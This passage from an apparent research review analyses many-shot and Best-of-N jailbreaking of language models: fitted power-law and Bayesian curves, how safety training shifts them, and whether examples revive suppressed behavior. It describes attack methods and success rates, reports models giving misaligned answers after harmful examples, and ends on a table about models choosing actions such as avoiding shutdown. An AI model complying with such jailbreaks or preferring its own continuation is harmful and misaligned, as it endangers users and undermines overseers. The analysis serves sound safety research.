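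These models show why a power law is natural to expect, but they don't explain the measured curves. Both give an exponent of 1 for every task and model size, whereas the measured exponent varied with model size. On the harmful requests, the curves were so shallow that, if *K* is 0, the exponent can't have been much above 0.1. The team left testing the two models to later work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the harmful question fixed and added examples before it. With one example, the last token's activation lay among those for harmful prompts. It moved steadily away as they added more, and at 16 it lay among those for harmless prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar change during role-play at about the same place, where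 the answer begins.

The team argues that reading the examples has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them. In their derivation, they assume that each step is small and they average over the examples instead of adding them up, so 100 examples that all push in the same direction move the activation no further than one does. The drift is a useful observation, but the formula as written doesn't explain why longer prompts work better.

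A third approach treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing, much as the simulation account does for persona prompts. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, apply it to models that read both text and images. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, with a small prior probability λ of the harmful one. If each harmful example adds the same amount of evidence δ, Bayes' rule gives

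$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful mode})}{P(\text{safe mode})} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + n\delta$$

If λ = 0.001 and δ = 0.1 (again invented values), the probability of the harmful mode is about 3% after 35 examples, 50% after 69 and 96% after 100. This curve is S-shaped, and *L* eventually falls faster than any power of *n*, so it doesn't follow a power law. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise predicts a sudden change as examples accumulate, and uses a fitted Bayesian model to predict where it will occur.

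Zhang and colleagues report that several models gave harmful answers more often as the number of harmful examples increased. Their formula predicts this, but nearly any other account would too. They also sorted the internal states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, into clusters and found that two clusters described the states better than one, three or four. This is only modest support for two modes, because they collected the states under different kinds of prompt, and the clusters could reflect the prompts.

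Arora and colleagues fitted the power law, its bounded version, an S-shaped curve and a Bayesian formula to results from seven Gemma and Llama models on a mix of harmless and harmful tasks, and none clearly fit best. The power law had the largest average error (0.168) and the S-shaped curve the smallest (0.160), but most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The formulas differed more in forecasting. In a test on small models trained on synthetic data, each formula was fitted to the first 5% of every curve and used to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula's error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

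The power law therefore seems to describe the many-shot curve well but not to show what causes it, because formulas based on quite different assumptions fit about as closely.

### Repeated attempts follow a separate law

Another power law in the jailbreak literature looks almost the same and is easy to confuse with this one. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models the same harmful request over and over with small random changes, such as altered capitalization, until one version worked. With *N* attempts per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once followed

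$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b}$$

Here *N* is the number of separate attempts, whereas *n* in the many-shot law is the number of examples in a single prompt. Each attempt uses a fresh prompt, so the model learns nothing from earlier attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, the success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both 2024 models. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time.

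The cause of this law is much better understood. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from one request that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a request has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is faster than a power law. If *p* is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. If *p* is 0.0001, it is about 1% and 5%. When a test set contains enough of these very hard requests, they slow the improvement in the average until it follows a power law, even though no single request does. On Llama 3 8B, every request eventually succeeded, so there was no group of very hard requests, and the average improved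 faster than a power law, which confirmed this explanation.

The smooth many-shot curve could also be an average of sharper changes. The model might switch to harmful answers after a different number of examples for each question, and averaging over questions would then smooth out the jumps. This could reconcile the power law with the sudden changes that the Bayesian accounts predict, but it remains a conjecture because Schaeffer and colleagues studied only repeated attempts.

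The two methods also work well together. When Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt in front of each altered request, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274.

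## What safety training changes in the many-shot curve

The many-shot power law, *L* = *Cn*<sup>−α</sup> + *K*, has three constants that safety training could change. Increasing *C* raises the curve's intercept, but this only makes an attacker use more examples. To protect a model against prompts of any length, training would have to bring the exponent α close to zero or raise the floor *K*.

### The intercept rises and the exponent stays

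Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary post-training, which included no examples of the attack. They tracked the insult task through supervised fine-tuning, and both the insult and deception tasks through reinforcement learning. In every case the intercept rose and the exponent did not fall.

The vertical axis shows negative log-likelihood, so a higher intercept means that harmful answers have become less likely. One figure caption in the paper says that training decreases the intercept. This must be a mistake, because the main text says the intercept rises, and the caption also says that harmful behavior became less likely when the prompt contained no examples.

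Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in general, which makes every unlikely answer less likely, harmful or not. To check this, the team varied the temperature, a setting that evens out or sharpens the model's probabilities. The best setting reversed only a small part of the rise in the curve that reinforcement learning had caused, so greater confidence explains little of that rise.

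They then trained models on the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, in all eight combinations, but they always trained the model to give a harmless answer. After up to a billion tokens of this training, they tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples.

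Both kinds of training again raised the intercept and left the exponent almost unchanged. The results were qualitatively the same even when attacks made up as much as half of the reinforcement learning prompts, and *K* didn't shift noticeably either. The supervised model had learned to answer harmlessly so well that harmless examples in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, but harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely at nearly the same rate as before.

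How much a higher intercept helps depends on the exponent. In the earlier example, where α was 0.5, doubling *C* raised the number of examples needed from 100 to 400. In general, if *K* is 0, doubling *C* multiplies the number by 2<sup>1/α</sup>.

| Exponent α | Effect of doubling *C* on the examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 0.25 | 16 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many |

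Claude 2.0's curves for harmful requests were about as shallow as the last row, so a higher intercept could protect a model quite well if its context window is short. But combining the examples with another jailbreak can lower the intercept, and halving *C* would divide the number of examples an attacker needs by the same factor. Anil and colleagues therefore doubt that a defense can last if it leaves the exponent unchanged.

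There is good evidence that the exponent stays the same for short prompts, but the tests of targeted training stopped at 30 examples, so the paper's conclusion about prompts of any length is an extrapolation. Some of the rise in the curve may also reflect a change of style rather than greater reluctance. Reinforcement learning on the attack made the harmless reference answers less likely too, probably because the model had moved away from their wording, and the same drift would raise the curve for harmful answers. The team also leaves open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning could do better.

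### Examples as evidence

Arora and colleagues offer an explanation for why training might delay the attack without preventing it. Like the Bayesian account of multimodal jailbreaks, theirs treats the examples as evidence, here about which task the model is supposed to be doing. Suppose there are two candidates, answering harmfully (*H*) and answering safely (*S*), and the model starts by giving *H* a small prior probability λ. If each example has probability *p*<sub>H</sub> under the harmful task and *p*<sub>S</sub> under the safe one, then by Bayes' rule each example multiplies the odds of the harmful task by the likelihood ratio *r* = *p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*<sub>S</sub>. After *n* examples, the odds are

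$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times r^n$$

Setting this to 1 gives the number of examples at which the two tasks are equally likely:

$$n = \frac{\log\left((1-\lambda)/\lambda\right)}{\log r}$$

The table shows some values.

| Prior of the harmful task | Examples needed if *r* = 2 | Examples needed if *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 | 72 |
| One in a million | 20 | 145 |
| One in a billion | 30 | 217 |

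If *r* is 2, training that makes the harmful task a thousand times less likely at the start delays its return by only ten examples. As long as *r* is above 1, enough examples will bring the task back from any starting probability above zero. If training lowered *r* to 1, the examples would carry no information, so adding more would have no effect.

To fit this idea to measurements, Arora and colleagues calculate the probability of the next harmful answer by weighting the two tasks by their probabilities after *n* examples:

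$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = \frac{\lambda\, p_H^{\,sn+1} + (1-\lambda)\, p_S^{\,sn+1}}{\lambda\, p_H^{\,sn} + (1-\lambda)\, p_S^{\,sn}}$$

The constant *s* is a learning speed, which lets an example count for more or less than one full update. *p*<sub>H</sub> is interpreted as the model's knowledge of the task, or how reliably it gives the harmful answer once it is certain the prompt calls for it. The formula therefore separates three things that safety training might change: the prior, the knowledge and the speed. It assumes that all examples carry the same evidence, which is a considerable simplification.

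### Small models with five known sources

The team first tested the law on small models whose true prior they knew, because nobody knows the true prior of a commercial model. They built five random text generators and trained the models from scratch on an equal mixture of the generators' output. The models had between 1 and 16 layers and at most 114 million weights. Each test prompt was a series of short samples from one generator, and the team measured how well the model predicted the last token of each sample.

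The fitted constants were reasonable. The priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be for an equal mixture, and longer samples gave a higher learning speed. This is some reason to trust conclusions about training drawn from the law.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the models on text from one favored generator. According to the paper, small amounts of this training changed the prior a great deal but not the models' knowledge of the other four generators. With more training, that knowledge changed too, and the models became worse at the other four even when the prompt contained many samples. Larger models needed more training before this happened.

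The detailed results are more complicated than the summary. Knowledge reportedly changes after about the same amount of training in models of every size, while the prior changes more slowly in larger models. If so, the order in which the two change may depend on model size, and a pattern found in a tiny model might not hold for a large one.

Direct preference optimization, with the favored generator's text as the preferred response, affected knowledge more widely, including knowledge of the favored generator. It also changed the shape of the curves, so every formula the team tried fitted them less well. The typical error of the Bayesian law was 0.028 after pretraining, 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after preference training, so the law was least accurate for post-trained models, which are the ones that matter for safety.

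These experiments show that post-training can lower a prior while leaving the knowledge intact, and that enough post-training can damage the knowledge too. They don't show how much it would take to damage the knowledge in a real assistant. The training also differed from safety training because it taught the models to produce one kind of text everywhere, whereas an assistant learns to refuse some requests and answer others.

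### Evidence from real models

The team next tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They used two reasoning tests, three sets of personality questions covering Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and a set of harmful requests based on HarmBench. For each model and test, they built 50 prompts that filled the context window.

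Other formulas fitted these curves about as well as the Bayesian law. The Bayesian law forecast the small models' curves more accurately when the team fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve, but when they used the first 10%, the power law had a slightly lower average error (0.042 against 0.044).

More seriously, the law fitted the harmful requests poorly. Its error on the personality questions was 1 to 11% of the average probability, depending on the model. On the harmful requests, it ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 121% for one of the small Gemma models. The rival formulas mostly fitted them poorly too. The paper's claim that the law accurately predicts when suppressed behavior returns is therefore fair for yes/no personality questions but much too strong for jailbreaks. The jailbreak measure was also narrow, since it covered only the probability that the reply would open with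 one fixed compliant phrase.

The most direct evidence about safety training comes from comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for the harmful requests and for all three personality traits. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of the unsafe task approached 1 in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that real instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task, perhaps because it uses so much less computing power than pretraining.

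The paper's own fitted constants don't support its use of the word "merely". Knowledge here means the probability of the right answer once the model is certain which task it is doing. The range for each trait covers answers that show the trait and those that show its absence.

| Test | Speed, base | Speed, tuned | Knowledge, base | Knowledge, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
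| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

Safety training had opposite effects on personality questions and harmful requests. On personality questions, the tuned model learned at a quarter to under half of the base model's speed but ended up answering far more consistently. On harmful requests, it learned faster but used the compliant opening only 39% of the time even after the examples had had their full effect, compared with 85% for the base model. In the power law, this drop corresponds to a rise in the floor *K* from about 0.17 to 0.94. Anil and colleagues named a higher floor as one of the two changes that would really help.

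I wouldn't put much weight on the higher floor either. The tuned model may comply in different wording. Constants fitted together can also compensate for one another, so a change in any of them, including the prior, may be partly an artifact of the rest. The comparison shows quite clearly that examples still bring out the personality traits after tuning. It doesn't show that tuning changed only the prior, and it covers a single pair of models whose tuning served many purposes besides safety.

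### A theorem about prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. Their theorem makes three assumptions.

- The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight *w* above zero, and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight.
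- The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number, whatever the prompt.
- On text from the bad component, each new sentence gives on average more than a fixed amount β of evidence for that component over the good one.

Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the whole model's average score to within any chosen margin ε of the bad component's limit, and its length in sentences need be no more than

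$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof uses a prompt drawn from the bad component. Each sentence of the prompt shifts the mixture toward that component, just as each example shifts the odds in Arora and colleagues' law.

Suppose β is 5 and ε is 0.1. Then 3.5 sentences are enough if *w* is one in a million, and 4.9 are enough if it is one in a billion. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/*w*.

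Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards, each of which makes the attack longer but doesn't rule it out. The attack length needed grows in proportion to the length of a protective system prompt. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies. If the developer samples several answers and shows only the best, the attack length needed grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

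The mathematics is sound, so any doubts are about the assumptions. The theorem needs the model to have a component that stays bad whatever text comes before and remains distinguishable from the good one throughout. It isn't enough that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A model that could produce an occasional rude sentence, but had no lasting tendency to continue rudely, wouldn't qualify. The theorem also doesn't apply if *w* is exactly zero, which is what removing the behavior would mean here. It therefore makes precise the worry that suppression isn't enough, but it doesn't show that any particular behavior in a real model is merely suppressed rather than removed.

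The team tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. They had no way to extract a bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and sampled prompts from that copy. They estimated that about three sentences should be enough to make the chat model disagreeable, and they measured the change at about that length. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

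They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model. Safety training may thus make bad behavior rarer but also stronger evidence of a hostile character, because it raises the likelihood ratio. If the Assistant persona gives a hostile answer 10% of the time and a hostile character gives it 90% of the time, one hostile example multiplies the odds of the hostile character by 9. If training cuts the Assistant's rate to 1%, the same example multiplies those odds by 90.

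The rise in β could outweigh the lower prior. If training cut *w* from one in a million to one in a billion but raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt length in the theorem would fall from 17.5 sentences to 4.9. The near-certain answers that Arora and colleagues found in tuned Llama fit this idea, though the model's slower learning on personality questions suggests the opposite. Wolf and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture, based on one family of models and two behaviors.

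### Whether both laws can be right

Under both the power law and the Bayesian law, the main effect of the training tested so far is that the attack needs more shots to succeed. The two laws give different estimates of how many more.

| | Power law | Bayesian law |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of safety training | Raises *C* | Lowers the prior |
| Effect on the number of examples needed | Multiplies it | Adds a fixed number |
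| What would stop a long prompt | α near 0, or a high *K* | *r* near 1, or low *p*<sub>H</sub> |

If training multiplies the number of examples the attack needs, a developer could train the model enough to push the attack beyond any realistic context window. Adding only ten examples at a time would not be enough against windows of millions of tokens.

One way to reconcile the laws is to suppose that each example counts for less than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* assumes that the evidence from *n* examples grows as *n*<sup>1−*d*</sup>, where *d* is a discount between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.5 and it takes 100 examples to overcome a prior of one in a million, it takes 225 to overcome a prior of one in a billion. A lower prior therefore now multiplies the number of examples needed.

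The researchers also changed the prior more directly than training does, by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward or away from a personality trait while adding up to 128 examples of that trait. Steering toward the trait moved the whole curve to shorter prompts, and steering away moved it to longer ones. The fitted model predicted the crossover point with a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that an internal change can delay in-context learning without stopping it. The discount is less convincing because the researchers added it to match power laws others had observed, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule.

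The power law might also come from averaging over requests, as it does for repeated jailbreak attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average success rate over repeated attempts follows a power law only if the test set contains enough requests with success rates near zero, and that the distribution of those rates determines the exponent.

The same mathematics could apply to many-shot prompts. Suppose the examples add evidence δ per example to the log odds of the harmful task, and the probability of a harmful answer is about equal to the probability of that task. Writing *a* for log((1 − λ)/λ), a single request follows

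$$L(n) = \log\left(1 + e^{a - n\delta}\right)$$

This falls in a nearly straight line until *n*δ approaches *a*, and then exponentially. Now suppose that δ differs between requests and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once *n* is well above *a*, the average over requests is

$$\bar{L}(n) \approx \frac{a^2/2 + \pi^2/6}{n}$$

This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and the prior affects only the numerator. The average reaches 1 at about 97 examples with a prior of one in a million, and at about 216 with a prior of one in a billion. Training that lowered only the prior would raise the intercept and leave the exponent unchanged, and Anil and colleagues observed this pattern. A different distribution of δ would give a different exponent, which would be smaller if more requests had δ near zero.

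This is only a possibility, because it requires many requests for which each example carries almost no evidence, and none of these studies measured how the evidence varies between requests. Plotting the many-shot curve separately for each request, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for repeated attempts, would test it directly. The existing evidence on the curve's shape is mixed. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* fits an S-shaped curve to some of its jailbreak results and predicts the rest with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. But success rates run from 0 to 100%, so almost any account would predict roughly that shape. The *Belief Dynamics* model fitted averages better than individual results, which counts slightly against the idea that individual requests follow clean Bayesian curves.

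Even for repeated attempts, the power law may be only approximate. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the exponent never settled, going from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred or a thousand. With a test set of 400 requests, the curve for one small Qwen model also fell much faster than expected after about 100 attempts. If many-shot curves are averages of a similar kind, their exponents could also change as prompts get longer, so one that looks constant over 30 examples might be quite different over thousands.

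## Do the examples revive old behavior or teach new behavior?

The many-shot curve shows how quickly harmful answers become likely as examples accumulate, but not where those answers come from. The examples may revive behavior that safety training had suppressed, or they may teach the model something it couldn't do before. A third possibility is that any sufficiently long prompt weakens refusal and the content of the examples hardly matters.

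The explanation based on prompt length also implies that safety training suppressed the harmful behavior, since long harmless text can't teach a model to be harmful. It differs from revival by examples because it requires only a long prompt, not one that contains examples of the behavior.

| Test | Revival by examples | New learning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples on other topics | Harmful answers, with facts the examples lack | Harmful answers only if the examples imply a rule that covers the new topic | Harmful answers |
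| Harmless text of the same length | No change | No change | Harmful answers |
| Harmful examples given to a model that never had the behavior | No change | Harmful answers | No change |

The predictions in the top row overlap. A model could learn a rule such as "answer every question in this conversation" from examples on several topics, then apply it to a topic the examples didn't cover. Success on a new topic therefore doesn't show that the model's willingness to answer predates the examples. It is better evidence that the model's knowledge does, because a rule about answering couldn't teach it chemistry or law.

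### Examples on the wrong topic

In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues drew the examples and the final question from the same set. Someone seeking dangerous information can't write such examples without already knowing the answers. So the team tested whether examples on other topics would work. They asked Claude 2.0 questions about deception after showing it examples about deception, about discrimination only, or about every harmful topic in their set except deception.

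The mixed examples worked about as well as the ones on deception. The examples on discrimination alone failed.

That failure is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, because those prompts also contained a long series of harmful answers. The success of the mixed examples is evidence that the model still had knowledge that safety training had suppressed. None of those examples dealt with deception, so any specific facts in the model's answers must have come from its weights. This is an inference from the design, however, because the judge only sorted answers into refusals and potentially harmful responses. Nobody checked how many correct facts the answers contained or whether those facts were missing from the examples.

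Deception was also a favorable case. When the team repeated the test, leaving out each of its four categories in turn, mixed examples worked less well than matched ones for most categories, though success still rose steadily with the number of examples. In the repeat on HarmBench, examples from the same category as the request helped most when the prompt was short. Matching the topic evidently helps. The matched examples may supply content the model can use, which would be new learning, or they may just be clearer evidence that harmful answers on this topic belong in the conversation.

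The narrow examples would fail in this way if the model treats examples as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadly harmful speaker has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, a speaker who is harmful only about discrimination has 9 in 10,000, and a safe speaker has the rest. Twenty discriminatory answers nearly rule out the safe speaker, but they fit the other two equally well, so the narrow speaker remains nine times as likely as the broad one. The chance of a harmful answer about deception therefore stays near 10%, however many such examples follow. Examples on several topics also rule out the narrow speaker, which leaves the broadly harmful one.

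A more mundane explanation is that the model may have picked up a habit of writing prejudiced essays, which is little use for a question that asks for a plan. In the sample answers that Anil and colleagues print, the one on discrimination is an argumentative essay, while those for the other categories are numbered instructions. The published results for narrow examples cover only this pair of topics, so they can't show which explanation is right.

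### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that emergent misalignment can occur without fine-tuning. They found that a few examples of bad behavior in one domain can make a model give bad answers to harmless questions in unrelated domains.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what causes it. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts containing eight answers with reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, and varied how those answers were presented. In one version, the answers appeared as earlier replies to users, followed by a space for the next reply. In another, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects such as wishes or philosophy, and a judge model marked the answers that were both coherent and clearly misaligned.

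The model gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as earlier replies than when it appeared as documents, where the rate was under 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples for each domain. It hardly changed when the team dropped every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when the financial examples appeared as replies and 1.1% of the time when they appeared as documents. In one case, the model recommended that a user who felt isolated after moving abroad cut off existing social support to force an adjustment.

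The team then kept the document format but varied whether the advice was harmful and whether the prompt asked the model to continue in the same way.

| Advice in the documents | No request to continue | Request to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about money | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Harmful, about sports | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe, same length, about money | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe, same length, about sports | 0.0% | 0.0% |

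The effect required both the harmful content and a sign that the model should continue in that style. Reading the advice was not enough, so absorbing bad information doesn't explain it. Length doesn't explain it either, since all the documents were nearly the same length. On Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often.

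These results favor revival of a disposition. Eight pieces of financial advice contain nothing about how to mistreat a lonely person, yet the model produced a reckless answer that fitted the question, so it must already have been able to write as a reckless adviser. A plain description of the character also worked in place of the examples, which suggests the examples mainly indicate which character to play. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a parallel in fine-tuning. Human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

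Liu and colleagues point out that the results in their table could simply reflect instruction-following. A model that follows instructions will give harmful answers when told to continue harmful text, and safe ones when told to continue safe text. This makes the result less surprising but doesn't count against suppression, because if a model can behave recklessly on request, training hasn't removed its ability to do so. Also, the prompts that presented the advice as earlier replies contained no explicit request to continue.

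The bigger limitation is that the effect depends on the model. Grok 4.1 also showed it, but when the harmful text came from a tool instead of its own earlier turns, it gave misaligned answers to a request to continue less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A set of smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Those models may have lost the disposition, or they may need a different prompt to show it.

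The type of question asked may explain the contrast with the failed discrimination examples. Anil and colleagues ended their prompts with a question that the model normally refuses. Most of the questions Liu and colleagues asked were harmless, so a reckless manner could spread to them without overcoming a refusal.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Research on in-context learning distinguishes task recognition, where the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, where it works out a new rule from the examples.

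Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and the model labels a new one correctly. It probably already knew how to judge reviews and needed the examples only to recognize the task. If random labels in the examples hardly hurt its accuracy, that confirms task recognition, because random labels contain no rule to learn. But if the examples reverse the labels, so that hostile reviews are marked "positive", a model that follows them has learned a rule that contradicts its pretraining.

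Language models both revive old behavior and learn new behavior from examples. Summarizing earlier research, Liu and colleagues note that a model's predictions depend on the order, labels and layout of the examples as well as their meaning, and that larger models can override the usual meanings of labels. The original many-shot study also includes a small case of task learning, in which the model adjusted to arbitrary speaker labels such as the names of two fruits. In one variant, the assistant spoke first, which the model had not encountered in training. The model's activations at the two labels were reversed at first, then became correct over the next few turns. The model could hardly have learned from pretraining that a fruit's name marks the assistant's turn.

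So a many-shot prompt can teach new behavior, and this is hardest to rule out for the yes/no personality questions. Suppose a safe model gives the decent answer 99% of the time. If it learns to reverse its usual answers, it will give the malevolent one 99% of the time. To do this, it only has to distinguish decent answers from malevolent ones, and safety training may have made it better at that. If the malevolent answer is usually "yes", the model could learn an even simpler rule and agree with everything.

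Either rule would produce a near-perfect score after 128 examples, and so would a revived psychopathic character. To tell a learned rule from a revived character, researchers could follow the yes/no examples with open-ended questions on another subject. The model would answer these normally if it had only learned an answer pattern, but would still sound psychopathic if the examples had revived a character.

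The constants that Arora and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B make it somewhat more likely that the examples teach an answer pattern than that they revive old behavior. After enough examples, the tuned assistant gave the expected answers to personality questions almost every time, but the base model did so only a little more than half the time. If the examples were reviving a trait that safety training had suppressed, the base model, which had no such training, should have shown it at least as readily. The tuned model may be better at picking up a rule from question-and-answer pairs. This evidence is weak, though, because base models often handle yes/no questions poorly.

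The insult task is harder to explain as the model picking up an answer pattern, because an insulting reply to a new question about guitars takes many well-chosen words. The examples supply some abuse to copy, but the model has to fit it to the question, using vocabulary it learned in pretraining.

The shape of the many-shot curve can't show whether the examples revive old behavior or teach new behavior, because power laws appear in both cases. Anil and colleagues found them on trivia questions, where knowing one answer doesn't help with the next, so the examples can teach the format and expected style of answer but not the missing facts. They also cite work on models that predict dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. The model has to work out the rule from numbers in its prompt, and its performance also follows a power law. Their mathematical sketch of how averaging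 over the examples could produce a power law doesn't settle the question either, because it works the same way whether the average identifies an old behavior or describes a new one.

### How much length explains

The length of a prompt has some effect of its own. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long, harmless text related to a harmful request raised the rate of harmful answers in three of four models, while irrelevant text had much less effect. A prompt can therefore revive suppressed behavior without containing any harmful examples. This supports the view that many-shot examples revive old behavior rather than teach new behavior, but it also means that part of the many-shot effect could come from the amount of text.

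Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The discrimination examples failed even though the prompts were long, and the insult task needed only about eight examples. Harmless conversation can even make a model safer. In Li and colleagues' persona experiments, five everyday exchanges sharply reduced unsafe answers from Gemma 3.

Length might matter more for the longest prompts, which gave Claude 2.0 nearly 70,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues didn't test the same harmful requests after harmless dialogue of that length, so we can't tell how much of the rise between 64 and 205 examples came from the additional harmful answers and how much from the additional text.

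### Models that never saw the material

All the models discussed so far in this section were pretrained on text from the open internet, so any behavior that the examples brought out could have come from pretraining. A cleaner test compares two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the relevant material. If examples produce the behavior in both models, they must be able to teach it, whereas an effect only in the model trained on the material means that they revive it.

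The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest to this for knowledge. The team used a list of suspicious terms to remove documents making up about 8% of the pretraining data. They trained models on the rest and an otherwise matching model on everything. They then tested both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, leaving out nearly a third of the original test because three other models could answer those questions from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

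Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The team trained one filtered model and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 documents of such questions, excluding any that touched on the filtered biology, and both scores rose by only about two points.

The team also put 16 worked questions on dangerous biology in the prompt before asking others. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Examples of how to answer therefore didn't make up for missing facts, though these models can use those facts when the prompt contains them.

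The experiment isn't quite a test of many-shot jailbreaking, because it used only sixteen examples and none of the models had been through safety training. The unfiltered model therefore had no refusals to overcome. The results show what examples can't teach a model, but not how well they bring back knowledge that a model has but has been trained not to reveal.

Filtering is also an imperfect way to create a model without the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that it is hard to label so much text well. If the filter misses some documents, the model may learn from them, and its later success might look like new learning when it is revival.

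A later experiment suggests that filtered models can also have a head start in learning the material they never saw. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then alternated ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model that was only filtered to predict them as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered model may have learned faster because it knew related subjects, or the extra steps may have made learning itself harder. Glarou and Jaggi tested fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the added resistance extends to examples in a prompt.

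For willingness, the control gives almost the opposite result. O'Brien and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, each with 1.7 billion weights. Another team had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. On average, versions of the filtered model were substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks that use examples than versions of the unfiltered model. They should have been less vulnerable if compliance with harmful requests came from harmful text in the training data.

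The most likely reason is that compliance doesn't need harmful training data. A model learns to answer questions from millions of harmless examples, and answering a harmful question uses the same skill. But to refuse, the model must tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it may learn that partly from harmful text. Filtering out that text would then weaken refusal without reducing compliance. O'Brien and colleagues caution that models this small may not be representative.

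*Alignment Pretraining* applies the control to dispositions. The team removed most discussion of AI from the training data, including stories about hostile machines, and gave the base models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned action and one that served a goal of the AI's own, such as avoiding shutdown. The questions came from articles and textbooks.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks |
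|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

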